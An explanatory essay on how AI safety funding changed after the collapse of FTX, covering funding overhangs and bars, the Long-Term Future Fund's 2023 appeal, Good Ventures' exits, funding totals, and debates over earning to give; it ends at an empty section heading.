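# AI safety funding and earning to give after the collapse of FTX

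## Why money seemed plentiful before FTX collapsed

Earning to give means choosing a job mainly for its pay to donate a large part of the income. The idea comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how time and money can do the most good. The main alternative is direct work, or working on a problem itself, for example in research, policy, grantmaking or running an organisation. Many members rank AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, among the most important problems.

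How the two paths compare depends partly on how much money a field already has. Until 2022, many people in the movement thought AI safety had more money than it could spend well, largely because of two fortunes. One belonged to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025). The other belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried and a few colleagues at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Money became scarcer after that, but scarcity alone doesn't show that people should have changed careers to earn more of it. A skilled person's work can be worth more than their donations, even in a field that is short of cash.

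### From earning to give to "talent gaps"

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people in the movement, promoted earning to give in its early years. In 2015 its co-founder Benjamin Todd argued for a change of emphasis in the 80,000 Hours article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. He defined a cause as short of a kind of talent when one more paid worker of that kind would produce much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary.

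AI safety was one example. Two university research centres had raised large grants for safety research and might not find enough good people to fill the posts. Elon Musk had just given $10 million, and Open Philanthropy had added only $1 million because it judged that this would cover the remaining high-quality proposals. Todd thought higher salaries would not help much, since the training takes years and few people were interested. A funder who hires computer scientists with no concern for the risk also can hardly tell from day to day whether they are making progress.

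Todd was partly answering an estimate that 50 to 80% of the movement should earn to give in the long run. That estimate used the Against Malaria Foundation as its model, which needs a couple of people to run it and can absorb millions of dollars. But the charity evaluator GiveWell had picked the foundation because money was its main bottleneck. The same reasoning gives the opposite answer when applied to a research institute that cannot fill its posts. Causes differ in how funding-constrained they are, meaning how much they are limited by a lack of money rather than a lack of people, ideas or management, so we can't infer much about AI safety from the answer for malaria nets.

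### The 2021 estimate

In a July 2021 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd wrote that he thought the imbalance had grown. He estimated that about $46 billion was committed to effective altruism, up from about $10 billion in 2015. Good Ventures and FTX accounted for $39 billion of it. The movement had about 7,400 active members and was growing more slowly than the money. It gave away about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of the committed money. Todd called all these figures "extremely rough" and had not checked them with the donors. They covered every cause, including global health.

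In 2021, FTX's founders had so far given only millions a year. They had no foundation, and their wealth was hard to turn into cash. Todd expected their giving to reach hundreds of millions a year eventually. Much of the money that seemed available was therefore expected future giving, which depended on the value of shares in one young company.

This plenty was known as a "funding overhang", meaning that more money was committed than the available people and projects could use well. Todd illustrated it with what he called semi-made-up numbers. He assumed that donors employed 30% of the movement's members at $100,000 each, and that capital yielded 2% a year indefinitely. In 2015, with $10 billion and 2,500 people, the income was $200 million and the salaries were $75 million, which left $125 million a year with nobody to spend it on. In 2021, with a rounded $50 billion and 7,500 people, the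 income was $1 billion and the salaries were $225 million, which left an overhang of $775 million a year.

Written out, the formula is:

surplus = 0.02 × capital − 0.3 × $100,000 × members

It turns negative only when capital drops below $1.5 million per member. Todd's numbers imply $4 million per member in 2015 and about $6.7 million in 2021, both well above that threshold.

Todd also compared the committed capital with the value of the members' future work. He valued the work of 7,400 people at $50,000 to $500,000 each per year over 20 remaining years, which gave a total of $7.4 billion to $74 billion. His central guess was $20 billion, less than half of the committed capital. Todd noted that in the economy as a whole, human capital is normally worth more than physical capital.

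Todd's career advice followed from this overhang, which he placed mainly in movement building and in "longtermist" causes, those concerned with humanity's long-run future, including AI risk. These areas lacked people who could think up large projects, run them or evaluate grants, and Todd typically valued one such person above a donor of several million dollars a year. FTX had arguably vindicated earning to give, since Bankman-Fried had gone into finance to donate, but success on that scale also reduced the need for more donors. Todd encouraged people early in their careers to consider other options very seriously first, though he granted that earning to give was still the best choice for some.

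Todd also warned in the article that FTX's value "could easily fall 80% in a market crash" or if a competitor displaced it. FTX's part of the $39 billion works out to about $18 billion, so such a fall would have removed more than $14 billion. Todd advised smaller donors to hold investments unlikely to fall at the same time as Facebook shares and cryptocurrency. He still expected the overhang to last at least five more years, and thought it more likely than not that another donor worth about $20 billion would appear.

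### The funding bar

About a year later, in *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, Todd (2022) objected that the term suggests a correct amount of money, beyond which more is useless. He explained in reply to a reader that if every project producing 10 units of good per dollar is already funded, a donor can still fund projects that produce 1 unit per dollar, then 0.1, and so on forever, so more money always does some good, though less and less per dollar.

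Todd preferred to talk about the funding bar, the cost-effectiveness of the last grant a funder is willing to make. In principle a funder finds it like this:

1. List every opportunity expected over the coming decades and rank them by the good each does per dollar.
2. Pay for the best one, then the next best, and continue until the money runs out.
3. Take the cost-effectiveness of the last grant as the bar, and refuse anything below it.

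More money lets funders go further down the list, which lowers the bar, while better projects raise it. The bar also gives the value of the marginal dollar, meaning the next dollar anyone gives, because that dollar pays for the best project that would otherwise go unfunded.

Todd could put numbers on the funding bar for GiveWell's charities because GiveWell compares everything with giving cash to poor people. The bar was roughly 10 times as cost-effective as cash in 2015, 7 times in 2021 and 8 times in 2022. Longtermist work has no such benchmark and nobody measured its bar, but Todd guessed that it fell from 10 units in 2015 to 2 at the peak, then rose to 3 after markets fell. If those guesses are right, an extra dollar for causes such as AI safety bought a fifth as much at the peak as in 2015. Todd thought a shift by a factor of 2 would rarely change anyone's decision, but a factor of 5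 or 10 might.

It moved so much further than GiveWell's partly because of how quickly extra money becomes less useful. In *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, Berger and Favaloro (2022) compared two hypothetical malaria charities. A bednet charity's first $10 million might do 1,100 units of good per dollar and its second $10 million 1,000, because it can expand into the next district. A charity researching new treatments might drop from 2,000 to 500, because there may not be another dozen suitable researchers to hire. AI safety, as Todd had described it in 2015, looked much more like the research charity.

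Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the movement, thought the term "funding overhang" still referred to something real. *What I mean by "funding overhang"* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) describes one stream of people willing to do projects and another of money available to pay for them. When there is far more money than those projects need, most of it goes unspent that year, and adding more barely changes how many people work on the problem. But one more capable person with a good project can usually get a grant without displacing anyone else. Cotton-Barratt thought longtermist direct work was in roughly this position and would be for a while.

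Donations were still useful. Donors would save unspent money for later years, when it might matter more. Some useful activities could still use more money, and a small donor with local knowledge might find a project that no large funder would. If a donation only replaced money that another donor would have given (the fungibility of donations), that donor would have more left in reserve.

In the comments under Todd's post, Cotton-Barratt argued that people could treat the value of spending more money now to get more work done now as close to zero, but not the value of money all things considered. The two writers disagreed less than their titles suggest. The all-things-considered value is what matters for people weighing a career of earning to give, because they would donate over decades, and it depends heavily on how long the reserve lasts.

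### Falling markets, then the end of the Future Fund

The reserve was already shrinking. Berger and Favaloro reported that Open Philanthropy's available assets had fallen by about 40% between the end of 2021 and July 2022 because the stock market declined. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2022, and it cut that to $350 million. Its total giving still rose, from roughly $400 million in recommended grants in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. The market decline slowed the growth in its spending, which had started from a very low rate.

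In February 2022, Bankman-Fried and three colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund to make grants to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) promised at least $100 million that year and, in principle, up to $1 billion. The upper figure was more than twice what Todd thought the whole movement was giving annually.

By June the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, but they were worth only about $20 million. Sixty of the AI grants came through the fund's "regrantors", more than 100 outsiders who were given budgets to recommend grants from their own networks and usually got an answer within 72 hours. Many grants went to individuals. One researcher got $37,500 for work on AI safety, and more than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000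 each for summer projects, mostly also on AI safety. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that the fund's total had reached $160 million by 1 September. The larger loss for AI safety was the money people had expected in later years.

The fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their statement, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues questioned the legitimacy of the business that had paid for the grants and warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

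An unnamed person quoted in Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire* said that about $90 million of promised grants would never arrive. Reuters reported in an article carried by MalaysiaNow (2023) that Korbinian Kettnaker, a PhD student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, had to drop out when the FTX money fell through.

Fear of having to return the money also kept some grantees from spending grants they had already received. Under US bankruptcy law, a failed company can try to recover payments it made in the 90 days before filing, and in some circumstances payments up to two years old. The health charity 1Day Sooner, which had received $350,000 in August, told Bloomberg News that it was leaving the money unspent. It had already spent an earlier $25,000 from a company that was now part of the bankruptcy. FTX's new managers did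 ask for donations back, and Coinlive's *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried's Charitable Donations* quoted their threat to go to court for the money, with interest.

Many of these people turned to Open Philanthropy. Its co-chief executive Holden Karnofsky announced on 10 November, in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022), that it would raise its bar for longtermist grants and was pausing most new commitments for about a month while it decided how far to raise the bar. It would consider FTX's former grantees alongside everyone else. Karnofsky still expected Open Philanthropy to spend billions of dollars on these causes over the coming decades.

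### The overhang without FTX

This calculation only illustrates how these losses affect Todd's formula. His figures imply about $21 billion for Good Ventures, $18 billion for FTX and $7 billion for everyone else. Removing FTX and cutting Good Ventures by 40%, with the others unchanged, leaves $19.6 billion. The 40% fall is measured from the end of 2021, some months after Todd's estimate. Some of the smaller donors held cryptocurrency and lost money too, so the last row leaves out the smaller donors altogether.

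| Case | Capital | Members | Income at 2% | Salaries | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd's 2015 example | $10bn | 2,500 | $200m | $75m | $125m |
| Todd's 2021 example | $50bn | 7,500 | $1,000m | $225m | $775m |
| No FTX, Good Ventures down 40% | $19.6bn | 7,500 | $392m | $225m | $167m |
| The same, with no other donors | $12.6bn | 7,500 | $252m | $225m | $27m |

There is a surplus even in the last row, and in the third row it is larger than the one Todd called an overhang in 2015. But the overhang had disappeared by Todd's other measure, which compares capital with the value of the members' work. His central guess for that value was $20 billion, roughly the same as the $19.6 billion of capital.

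The formula is too crude to show whether money was plentiful. It counts only the salaries of people inside the movement, yet Open Philanthropy's $350 million for GiveWell's charities in 2022 was more than twice the $167 million surplus. It pools all causes, so money meant for bednets appears as money available for AI research. The 2% yield is for a fund that lasts forever, while Moskovitz and Tuna intend to give away nearly everything in their lifetimes. A funder with a large stock of wealth also won't necessarily spend it in a given year. Sempere (2022), in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, plotted Open Philanthropy's annual grants against estimates of Moskovitz's fortune and saw little correlation. Most importantly, the formula leaves out the proposals that funders turn down and how good they are, and a shortage of money would show up there first.

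## The case that extra donations became valuable again

In late summer 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) told donors that it could not afford grants it wanted to make. The fund, which is now closing, had given mostly small grants since 2017, mainly for work on AI risk. Its money came from individual donors, Open Philanthropy and a few other institutions. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager whose forum name is Linch, wrote the appeal with Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, which housed the LTFF (Linch, 2023).

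### The Long-Term Future Fund's appeal

Linch and Parikh worked out the shortfall over six months like this:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants at $1m a month | $6.0m |
| Share of running costs | $0.2m |
| **Total wanted** | **$6.2m** |
| Donations expected without an appeal | $0.7m |
| Open Philanthropy's match on those donations | $1.4m |
| **Expected income** | **$2.1m** |
| **Gap** | **$4.1m** |

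Open Philanthropy had offered the fund $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. The fund expected $0.7 million in donations, which would use $1.4 million of the match. The remaining $2.1 million would match the next $1.05 million in donations, leaving donors to cover the last $0.95 million of the gap without a match. The fund therefore asked for $2 million on top of the donations it expected.

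The $1 million a month depended on a judgement by Asya Bergal, the outgoing chair, who had estimated a suitable funding bar from the money and the gaps across the field after November 2022. A higher bar would have meant a smaller shortfall. The fund had spent at that rate in 2022, when it paid out $12 million, but it took in only $7.4 million that year, so part of the 2023 shortfall was an older mismatch between income and spending.

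FTX's collapse was only one of the causes. Linch and Parikh thought it had reduced donations, partly because other organisations now had larger funding gaps, but they also blamed low prices for technology shares and cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied 40% of the fund's money in 2022, had meanwhile replaced its fixed grants with the temporary match. The two organisations wanted more distance from each other.

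The missing money would mostly have paid for people's time. Many applicants had just finished SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as intended), and wanted to continue the research they had begun there. One reader of the fund's list of marginal grants found that many, perhaps most, were salaries or stipends for six to twelve months. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, gives the fund's median AI safety grant as $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. Lawrence Chan, a guest fund manager, had assessed a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, but the fund was on course to support far fewer.

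Oliver Habryka, another manager, rated the next $1.3 million, or about 50 grants of median size, "among the best historical grant opportunities" of his time as a grantmaker. But he was unsure how valuable funding beyond about $2 million would be, and he had reservations about the fund itself. If the $2 million includes the match, he was unsure about roughly half of the $4.1 million gap.

Parikh guessed that $100 given immediately was as useful to the fund as $140 in three months, or about $350 in six months, after the match ended. Readers questioned this urgency, and one asked why the fund didn't pay half of each grant now and the rest once larger donors arrived. By Parikh's estimate, waiting would let a donor support 14 researchers instead of 10.

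Linch replied that living on a 12-month grant was already hard. With only three months of funding, researchers would spend much of their time looking for jobs, or leave for universities and companies. A fund also can't easily pay for a fraction of a graduate student's term. Linch was not sure Parikh's numbers were right, but thought the fund could not base its plans on money that nobody had promised, though it could probably borrow against a firm pledge. The reader's arithmetic would have been sound if the later money had been certain.

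By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, and Linch no longer considered it "very funding constrained" for the next six months or so. It could spend about $550,000 a month, enough for every project in the $1 million tier of its list and about half of those in the $5 million tier. By 21 December donors had used up the whole match, so they must have given at least $1.75 million, bringing the fund's income to at least $5.25 million of the $6.2 million it wanted. Extra donations were clearly useful that autumn, but a public appeal had closed most of the funding gap in about four months.

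Donors were less willing to give to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement and was part of the same fundraising appeal. By December it had drawn only $1.3 million of its own $3.5 million match.

Some potential donors doubted that AI safety work deserved their money. One reader would have sent the LTFF $300,000 to $400,000 at once, but worried that AI safety was a front for advancing AI capabilities. A higher funding bar does not address this worry, because the bar compares projects within a field. Someone who thinks the field does harm has no reason to give more when its money runs short.

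### The work Good Ventures stopped funding

A different kind of shortage appeared in 2024 because of one donor's choices. Todd described it that December in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, after serving as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The investor Jaan Tallinn largely finances the SFF, a grant programme in which several recommenders rank projects.

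Todd estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. It had recently stopped funding several kinds of work:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- problems that would matter even if alignment were solved, such as the possible sentience of digital minds
- the rationality community, a movement close to effective altruism that includes the forum LessWrong
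- outreach to high-school students

Other work was underfunded for different reasons. Foundations can't contribute to political campaigns. Many think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Todd thought Open Philanthropy was probably giving too little to technical safety groups, partly because it had struggled to hire grantmakers for that area. It had also judged that some organisations didn't meet its standard for funding.

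Todd guessed that many of these organisations could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF's latest round. The SFF had planned to give $5 million to $15 million, but found enough good proposals to give over $19 million. It also listed organisations that would have received more if it had given another $5 million or $10 million, though its recommenders had considered those less carefully.

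If Todd was right, a dollar for the best unfunded project in these categories did 1.5 to 3 times as much good as a dollar for a project at the ordinary funding bar. That is a good reason to choose one recipient over another, but a weaker reason to make major life changes, since even a factor of 3 is less than the factor of 5 that Todd had earlier thought might change someone's decision.

The value of filling a gap left by Good Ventures also depends on why it said no. Good Ventures said that working on so many causes had stretched it too thin, because its leaders had to spend time and energy on each one, and that dropping some projects was "not reflective of the value of their work". On that account, the projects were as good as before and now needed money more. Todd's list also includes organisations that Open Philanthropy assessed and found below its bar, and these are a bargain for another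 donor only if that assessment was wrong.

The exits came to less than 5% of Good Ventures' yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. At Open Philanthropy's 2022 level of giving, 5% is about $33 million across all causes. Even part of that could be hard for a programme of the SFF's size to replace.

Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance there, posted a defence in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024). He wrote that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks. In the past year, it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures, including some to organisations Good Ventures had stopped funding.

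A reader pointed out that someone who cared about a niche Good Ventures did not fund might switch from working in it to earning to give. According to lukeprog, people working on right-of-centre AI policy had no reason to switch, because millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for that work. His team had looked for years and found few projects that seemed good enough to fund.

Habryka replied that Good Ventures still provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Lukeprog rejected that figure, including for his own team. Habryka also argued that other funders declined most of the recommendations they received, which discouraged founders from working with the political right at all. The two positions are partly compatible, since there may be few good proposals because people have learned not to expect money. In that case, a new donor would have to be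 visible and patient before the money did much good.

Good Ventures has since reversed some of these decisions. By October 2025 it was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. In the meantime, Todd's article had persuaded at least one donor, a reader who commented on it, to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than planned so they could donate more soon.

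### What happened to total funding

Giving to AI safety had grown quickly before 2022. McAleese cites estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and about $40 million for 2019. His own figures come mainly from grant databases and cover work on severe risks from advanced AI, but not subjects such as privacy and fairness.

By his estimate, the FTX Future Fund gave AI safety about $32 million between February and August 2022, though it may not have paid all of this. The SFF replaced much of that money. Its giving to AI safety rose from about $7 million in 2022, according to an earlier version of McAleese's overview, to about $30 million in 2023. The next year the SFF gave much less and Open Philanthropy gave more:

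| Funder | AI safety grants in 2023 | AI safety grants in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46m | $63.6m |
| SFF | $30m | $13.2m |
| LTFF | $4.3m | $4m |
| Total | $80.3m | $80.8m |

The total these three funders gave each year barely changed after FTX collapsed, while more people were asking for money. Some money may be counted twice, because Open Philanthropy also gave to the LTFF, but the amounts are too small to change this conclusion.

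Application numbers are a sign of that demand. The LTFF was receiving about 1,000 applications a year by 2023, and SERI MATS accepted about 60 of the 460 applicants to its summer 2023 programme. Todd thought funding had failed to keep up with the growth of the AI safety community after ChatGPT's release.

McAleese drew a different lesson from the SERI MATS figures. The programme cost less than $1 million, so he thought there was surely enough money to run it, and suspected a shortage of people who could act as mentors or start such a programme. This fits with the LTFF's experience if people faced different shortages as they advanced. Places on the programme depended on experienced researchers, but those who finished it then needed someone to pay them. Overall, McAleese thought that more money, more talent and better leadership would each help.

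Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding depends on which sources are counted. McAleese put the total for 2024 at $111.2 million, including smaller funders, $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million in grants from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy provided 57% of that, which agrees with Todd's "more than half". Without the government money, the OpenAI grants and a $3 million fund set up by AI companies, its share rises to 72%. McAleese separately estimated that safety teams inside four AI companies cost about $32 million a year. That spending may reduce the risk, but it doesn't fund independent researchers who apply for stipends.

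Funders with a lot of money don't necessarily give much to AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021. McAleese estimated its AI safety funding for 2024 at only $5 million.

More recent figures are much higher. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave about $400 million in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The SFF gave about $35 million.

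Many of these numbers are best guesses, and some grants may be counted under two funders. Coefficient Giving's figure includes all public grants from two of its funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly. It therefore isn't directly comparable with McAleese's $63.6 million for 2024, though even half of $400 million would be about three times McAleese's figure. The evidence for a general shortage is strongest for 2023 and 2024.

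### Would someone else have paid?

Fungibility can make a donation less useful than it looks. Suppose a donor gives $10,000 to a project that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded in full. The project ends up with the same amount, and Open Philanthropy has $10,000 more for its next-best grant. The donation is therefore worth as much as that next grant, which can be much less than the value of the project the donor chose, though more than zero.

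The LTFF's old arrangement had this problem. When Open Philanthropy gave the fund fixed grants, an extra dollar from the public could lead it to give a dollar less. Linch and Parikh presented the match as an improvement, since each public dollar now brought in two more. But Open Philanthropy would have spent those two dollars on something else. A comment under the appeal gives examples that amount to this formula, where *r* is the value of a dollar in Open Philanthropy's hands compared with a dollar at the LTFF:

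value of donating $1 = 1 + 2 × (1 − *r*)

The donation is worth 2.8 times its face value if *r* is 0.1, but only 1.2 times if *r* is 0.9. At *r* = 1 the match adds nothing, and above 1.5 the donation does net harm because it pulls money away from better grants.

Nobody knew what *r* was. One reader suspected it was high, because Open Philanthropy had raised its bar so far that about half of its earlier longtermist grants would no longer pass, and the match might be a final grant to a fund that no longer met the standard. Parikh, however, took the match as some evidence that Open Philanthropy rated the fund's grants above its own alternatives. The appeal put the fund's past grants at about the same quality as Open Philanthropy's, though it called this "a pretty loose statement". If the next dollar to each would also do about equal good, *r* was about 1, and donors should have ignored the match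 and given because the fund's grants were good.

Donors can avoid much of the problem by paying for things Good Ventures can't or won't fund, such as political campaigns, some foreign think tanks and areas it has stopped funding. They can also fund projects before Open Philanthropy does. Todd thought it could easily miss individuals, urgent projects and new organisations that needed less than $250,000. A smaller donor could support these and then point Open Philanthropy to the ones that worked. People who already work in AI safety are well placed to do this, since they hear about projects early and can judge them.

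Other funders can still step in. A project that Good Ventures has dropped might get its money from the SFF, or from one of the philanthropists Open Philanthropy advises, and a small donor's gift would then only replace what they would have given. This is partly why the SFF's list of what it would have funded with another $5 million or $10 million was useful, since the organisations on it had room for more money even after the round.

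Donations may also help organisations that Good Ventures already supports. Todd noted that Good Ventures often provided 80% of such an organisation's money, which leaves the organisation exposed if Good Ventures cuts its funding. He thought a donor who reduced this dependence could probably be somewhat more effective than Good Ventures. The donor wouldn't need to find a project that every professional grantmaker has missed.

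Open Philanthropy had its own reasons to want more funders. In March 2025 its chief executive announced "a major change in our direction" (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). Open Philanthropy would do more to help other donors give. It had spent its first decade learning to give away billions of dollars from Good Ventures, which was now approaching the rate of spending its founders had planned.

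This weakens the fungibility objection. While Good Ventures was spending less than it intended, it could fund a good new project without giving up another. If a small donor funded the project instead, the money Good Ventures saved might sit unspent for years. A funder at its planned limit has to turn down grants it would like to make, so it can spend the saved money on one of them straight away. However, the limit has not been rigid for AI safety, since Coefficient Giving's spending in that area appears to have risen sharply in the same year.

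## Whether scarcer money was a reason to earn to give

Scarcer money was a reason for people to give more, or sooner, from the income they already had. Changing jobs to earn more made sense only if the extra donations would be worth more than the direct work, or the chance of it, that the person gave up.

Calls for more donors began within days of FTX's bankruptcy. Lewars (2022), in *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding*, wanted the movement to seek donors of every size, though some people then dismissed small donors as a waste of effort. More donors would make funding steadier. Because money is fungible, a small gift could also free a larger donor's money for riskier or less popular work.

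Others assumed there was a shortage and discussed how to produce more large donors. One idea was to pay experienced people up to $25,000 each to test business ideas, then help those who attracted investors, in return for a binding promise to donate about 90% of their shares. Critics instead concluded from FTX that the movement should stop trying to make fortunes.

### The case for many mid-sized donors

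In *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA* (2023), Abraham Rowe argued for a more ordinary kind of earning to give. Rowe had started a small animal-welfare group in 2016 with money from a $35,000 salary. The group came to rely on about 50 supporters and could have survived losing any one of them. Rowe later worked for an organization with around 100 times the revenue but about the same number of donors giving more than $1,000.

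Rowe compared three ways to raise $1 million:

- $850,000 from one donor and the rest from smaller ones
- $25 from each of 40,000 people
- $10,000 from each of 100 people

An organisation with a single main donor may have to close if that donor changes their mind. Finding 40,000 donors is nearly impossible for a small charity, but it can keep a hundred informed with a few dozen emails a year and survive losing several of them. If most of them leave at once, that is a useful sign that something is wrong with the work.

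Rowe was most interested in people giving $1,000 to $25,000 a year, which software engineers, doctors and lawyers can often afford. If 5,000 more people each gave $20,000 a year, they would add $100 million annually. Having more of these donors would also spread power, since a couple of dozen people controlled the money that most of the movement's jobs depended on.

That is nearly as much as McAleese's estimate of all AI safety funding in 2024, though Rowe's donors would support every cause, not only AI safety. The number of donors is also large for a movement that had about 7,400 active members in 2021.

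Most of Rowe's argument doesn't depend on a shortage of money. An organisation with one donor is at risk even when that donor is rich, as FTX's grantees found out. The argument also doesn't always require people to change jobs, because Rowe thought many employees of the movement's own organisations could give in this range. It supports having more people give more strongly than it supports leaving research to work in finance.

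Mid-sized donors also have trouble supporting large organisations. A reader pointed out that $75,000, which had let Rowe's group hire its first staff, would no longer pay one person's salary at most of the movement's organisations. The title of a December 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, described diversification as "nearly impossible" for mid-sized and large organisations in the short to medium term. This is plausible, since an organisation that spends $10 million a year would need 1,000 donors giving $10,000 each. But two or three donors giving that amount could fund a typical LTFF grant of $25,000, so they could do more for individual researchers and new groups.

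### People who could not get direct jobs

Someone who can't get a direct job anyway gives up much less by earning to give. In *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), a pseudonymous applicant describes trying for 20 positions and getting no offers. FTX collapsed years later, so the difficulty didn't begin with the shortage of money. In a 2021 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd estimated that about 240 suitable supporting roles appeared each year, while perhaps 1,000 members were early in their careers and looking for such jobs.

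When money became scarcer, the LTFF couldn't afford to support some of the AI safety researchers coming out of SERI MATS. The shortage made it harder for people in that position to get a direct job, and it also made donations more useful. Together, these effects are probably the best argument that scarcity itself was a reason to earn to give. Because trained people were waiting for funding, a donor could put one of them to work almost at once.

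In *Debate*, Tremlett (2025) asked the Forum's users whether too few people in the movement were earning to give. Most commenters agreed, and several mentioned the competition for jobs. Tobias Häberli was strongly against people in direct work switching as a general rule, but thought people outside it should earn to give, ideally after ruling out direct work.

The main dissenter was Caleb Parikh, posting as calebp, who had co-written the LTFF's appeal for money two years earlier. He wrote that billions of dollars were already available and that almost every funder he had spoken to felt "there aren't enough very exciting fundable projects". He added that many direct workers he knew wouldn't earn far more elsewhere, and that direct work gave people a better idea of where to donate.

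Parikh's report is hard to reconcile with the SFF round of late 2024, when recommenders found more good proposals than they had planned to fund. The phrase "very exciting" may explain part of the difference, because a funder with a high bar can see few projects worth backing while many applicants just below it go without money. Parikh was also describing the movement's projects in general, while Todd had pointed to particular gaps in AI safety. If both were right, a donor who could find those gaps could put extra money to good use, but there was no general need for more donors.

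Parikh also doubted that a shortage of jobs at the movement's own organisations was much of a reason to earn to give, because useful direct work exists elsewhere, such as on a congressional staff, and most people are not especially good at earning a lot of money. Another commenter, mhendric, replied that if strong candidates were competing for each job, applicants should consider earning to give unless they were clearly better than their rivals.

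### What 80,000 Hours advised

80,000 Hours had presented Bankman-Fried as a good example of earning to give. In May 2023 it announced that its advice now used him as a negative example and discussed the risks of harm and corruption at greater length. It had become more sceptical of "highly ambitious earning to give", though it did not rule it out.

In the same update, it removed founding a new project from its list of priority careers, partly because funding had changed after FTX collapsed. Scarcer money was therefore a reason against one kind of direct work, since new projects need funding.

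As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* still did not present the strategy as typically the best way to have an impact, but recommended that many people at least consider it. It fits best when someone is well suited to a high-paying job and has no equally good option for direct work, or wants to support an area that lacks money more than talent. 80,000 Hours advises against taking a harmful job to fund good work, even if the donations seem to outweigh the harm.

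80,000 Hours considered the danger of corruption minor in ordinary jobs such as accounting or engineering, but more serious where a person has a small chance of making a huge sum. People with a fortune to protect may be tempted to act unethically, and their mistakes affect more people. It suggested safeguards including advisers who will object, formal corporate governance, and a plan made in advance to share decisions about the money. Even so, it remained unsure how much to recommend pursuing a huge fortune to give away, because some paths allow a person to give hundreds of times more than others.

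That uncertainty is hard to avoid. Rowe's mid-sized donors would spread power and rarely face such temptations, but it would take 5,000 of them to give $100 million. One successful founder could give that much alone, but organisations would then depend on that founder as they had depended on Bankman-Fried.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on careers that help the arrival of highly capable AI go well. Its *Grantmaking for AI safety* recommends grantmaking to people with the right knowledge and judgement, because the field has too few grantmakers to spend its new money quickly.

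### Earning before AI takes the jobs

*Could this be an unusually good time to Earn To Give?* (The Sailor, 2025) argued for earning to give for reasons that had little to do with FTX. The Sailor, a military officer, assumed that AI would greatly reduce office jobs by 2030, hugely increase world output, and lock in extreme inequality. People who owned shares before then might be among the few altruists left with any economic power. The Sailor therefore concluded that altruists should earn as much as possible now, invest it, and give most of it later.

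The Sailor limited this advice to people without a clear path into alignment or AI governance, and was considering a financial job that paid £250,000 a year. Häberli calculated that four years on an even higher salary would leave savings of about £635,000 by the end of 2030, assuming initial savings of £50,000 and a 10% annual return. He guessed that more than 500 people in the movement would be richer than that by then. The Sailor replied that even a modest sum could grow enormously if invested before the boom.

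Marcus Abramovitch objected that, on these assumptions, only five to ten years remained to make AI safe, so people should work on the problem or donate now. The shortage of AI safety funding is also a reason to donate early, because a project that needed money in 2024 gains nothing from a fortune that arrives in the 2030s. The Sailor's plan is better suited to relieving poverty after a boom than to preventing a catastrophe before it.

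In the discussion, Abramovitch estimated that a high earner could give about £110,000 a year after tax and living costs. Another commenter, AGB, pointed out that this overstated the tax, because British donations are deductible. Someone who earned £250,000 and lived on £45,000 could donate about £185,000. Abramovitch thought £110,000 would make little difference to AI safety, and that organisations would much rather have a very good operations manager. McAleese replied that the money might pay for at least one full-time worker, but Abramovitch thought it would cover less than one after other costs.

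### Comparing a worker with a donor

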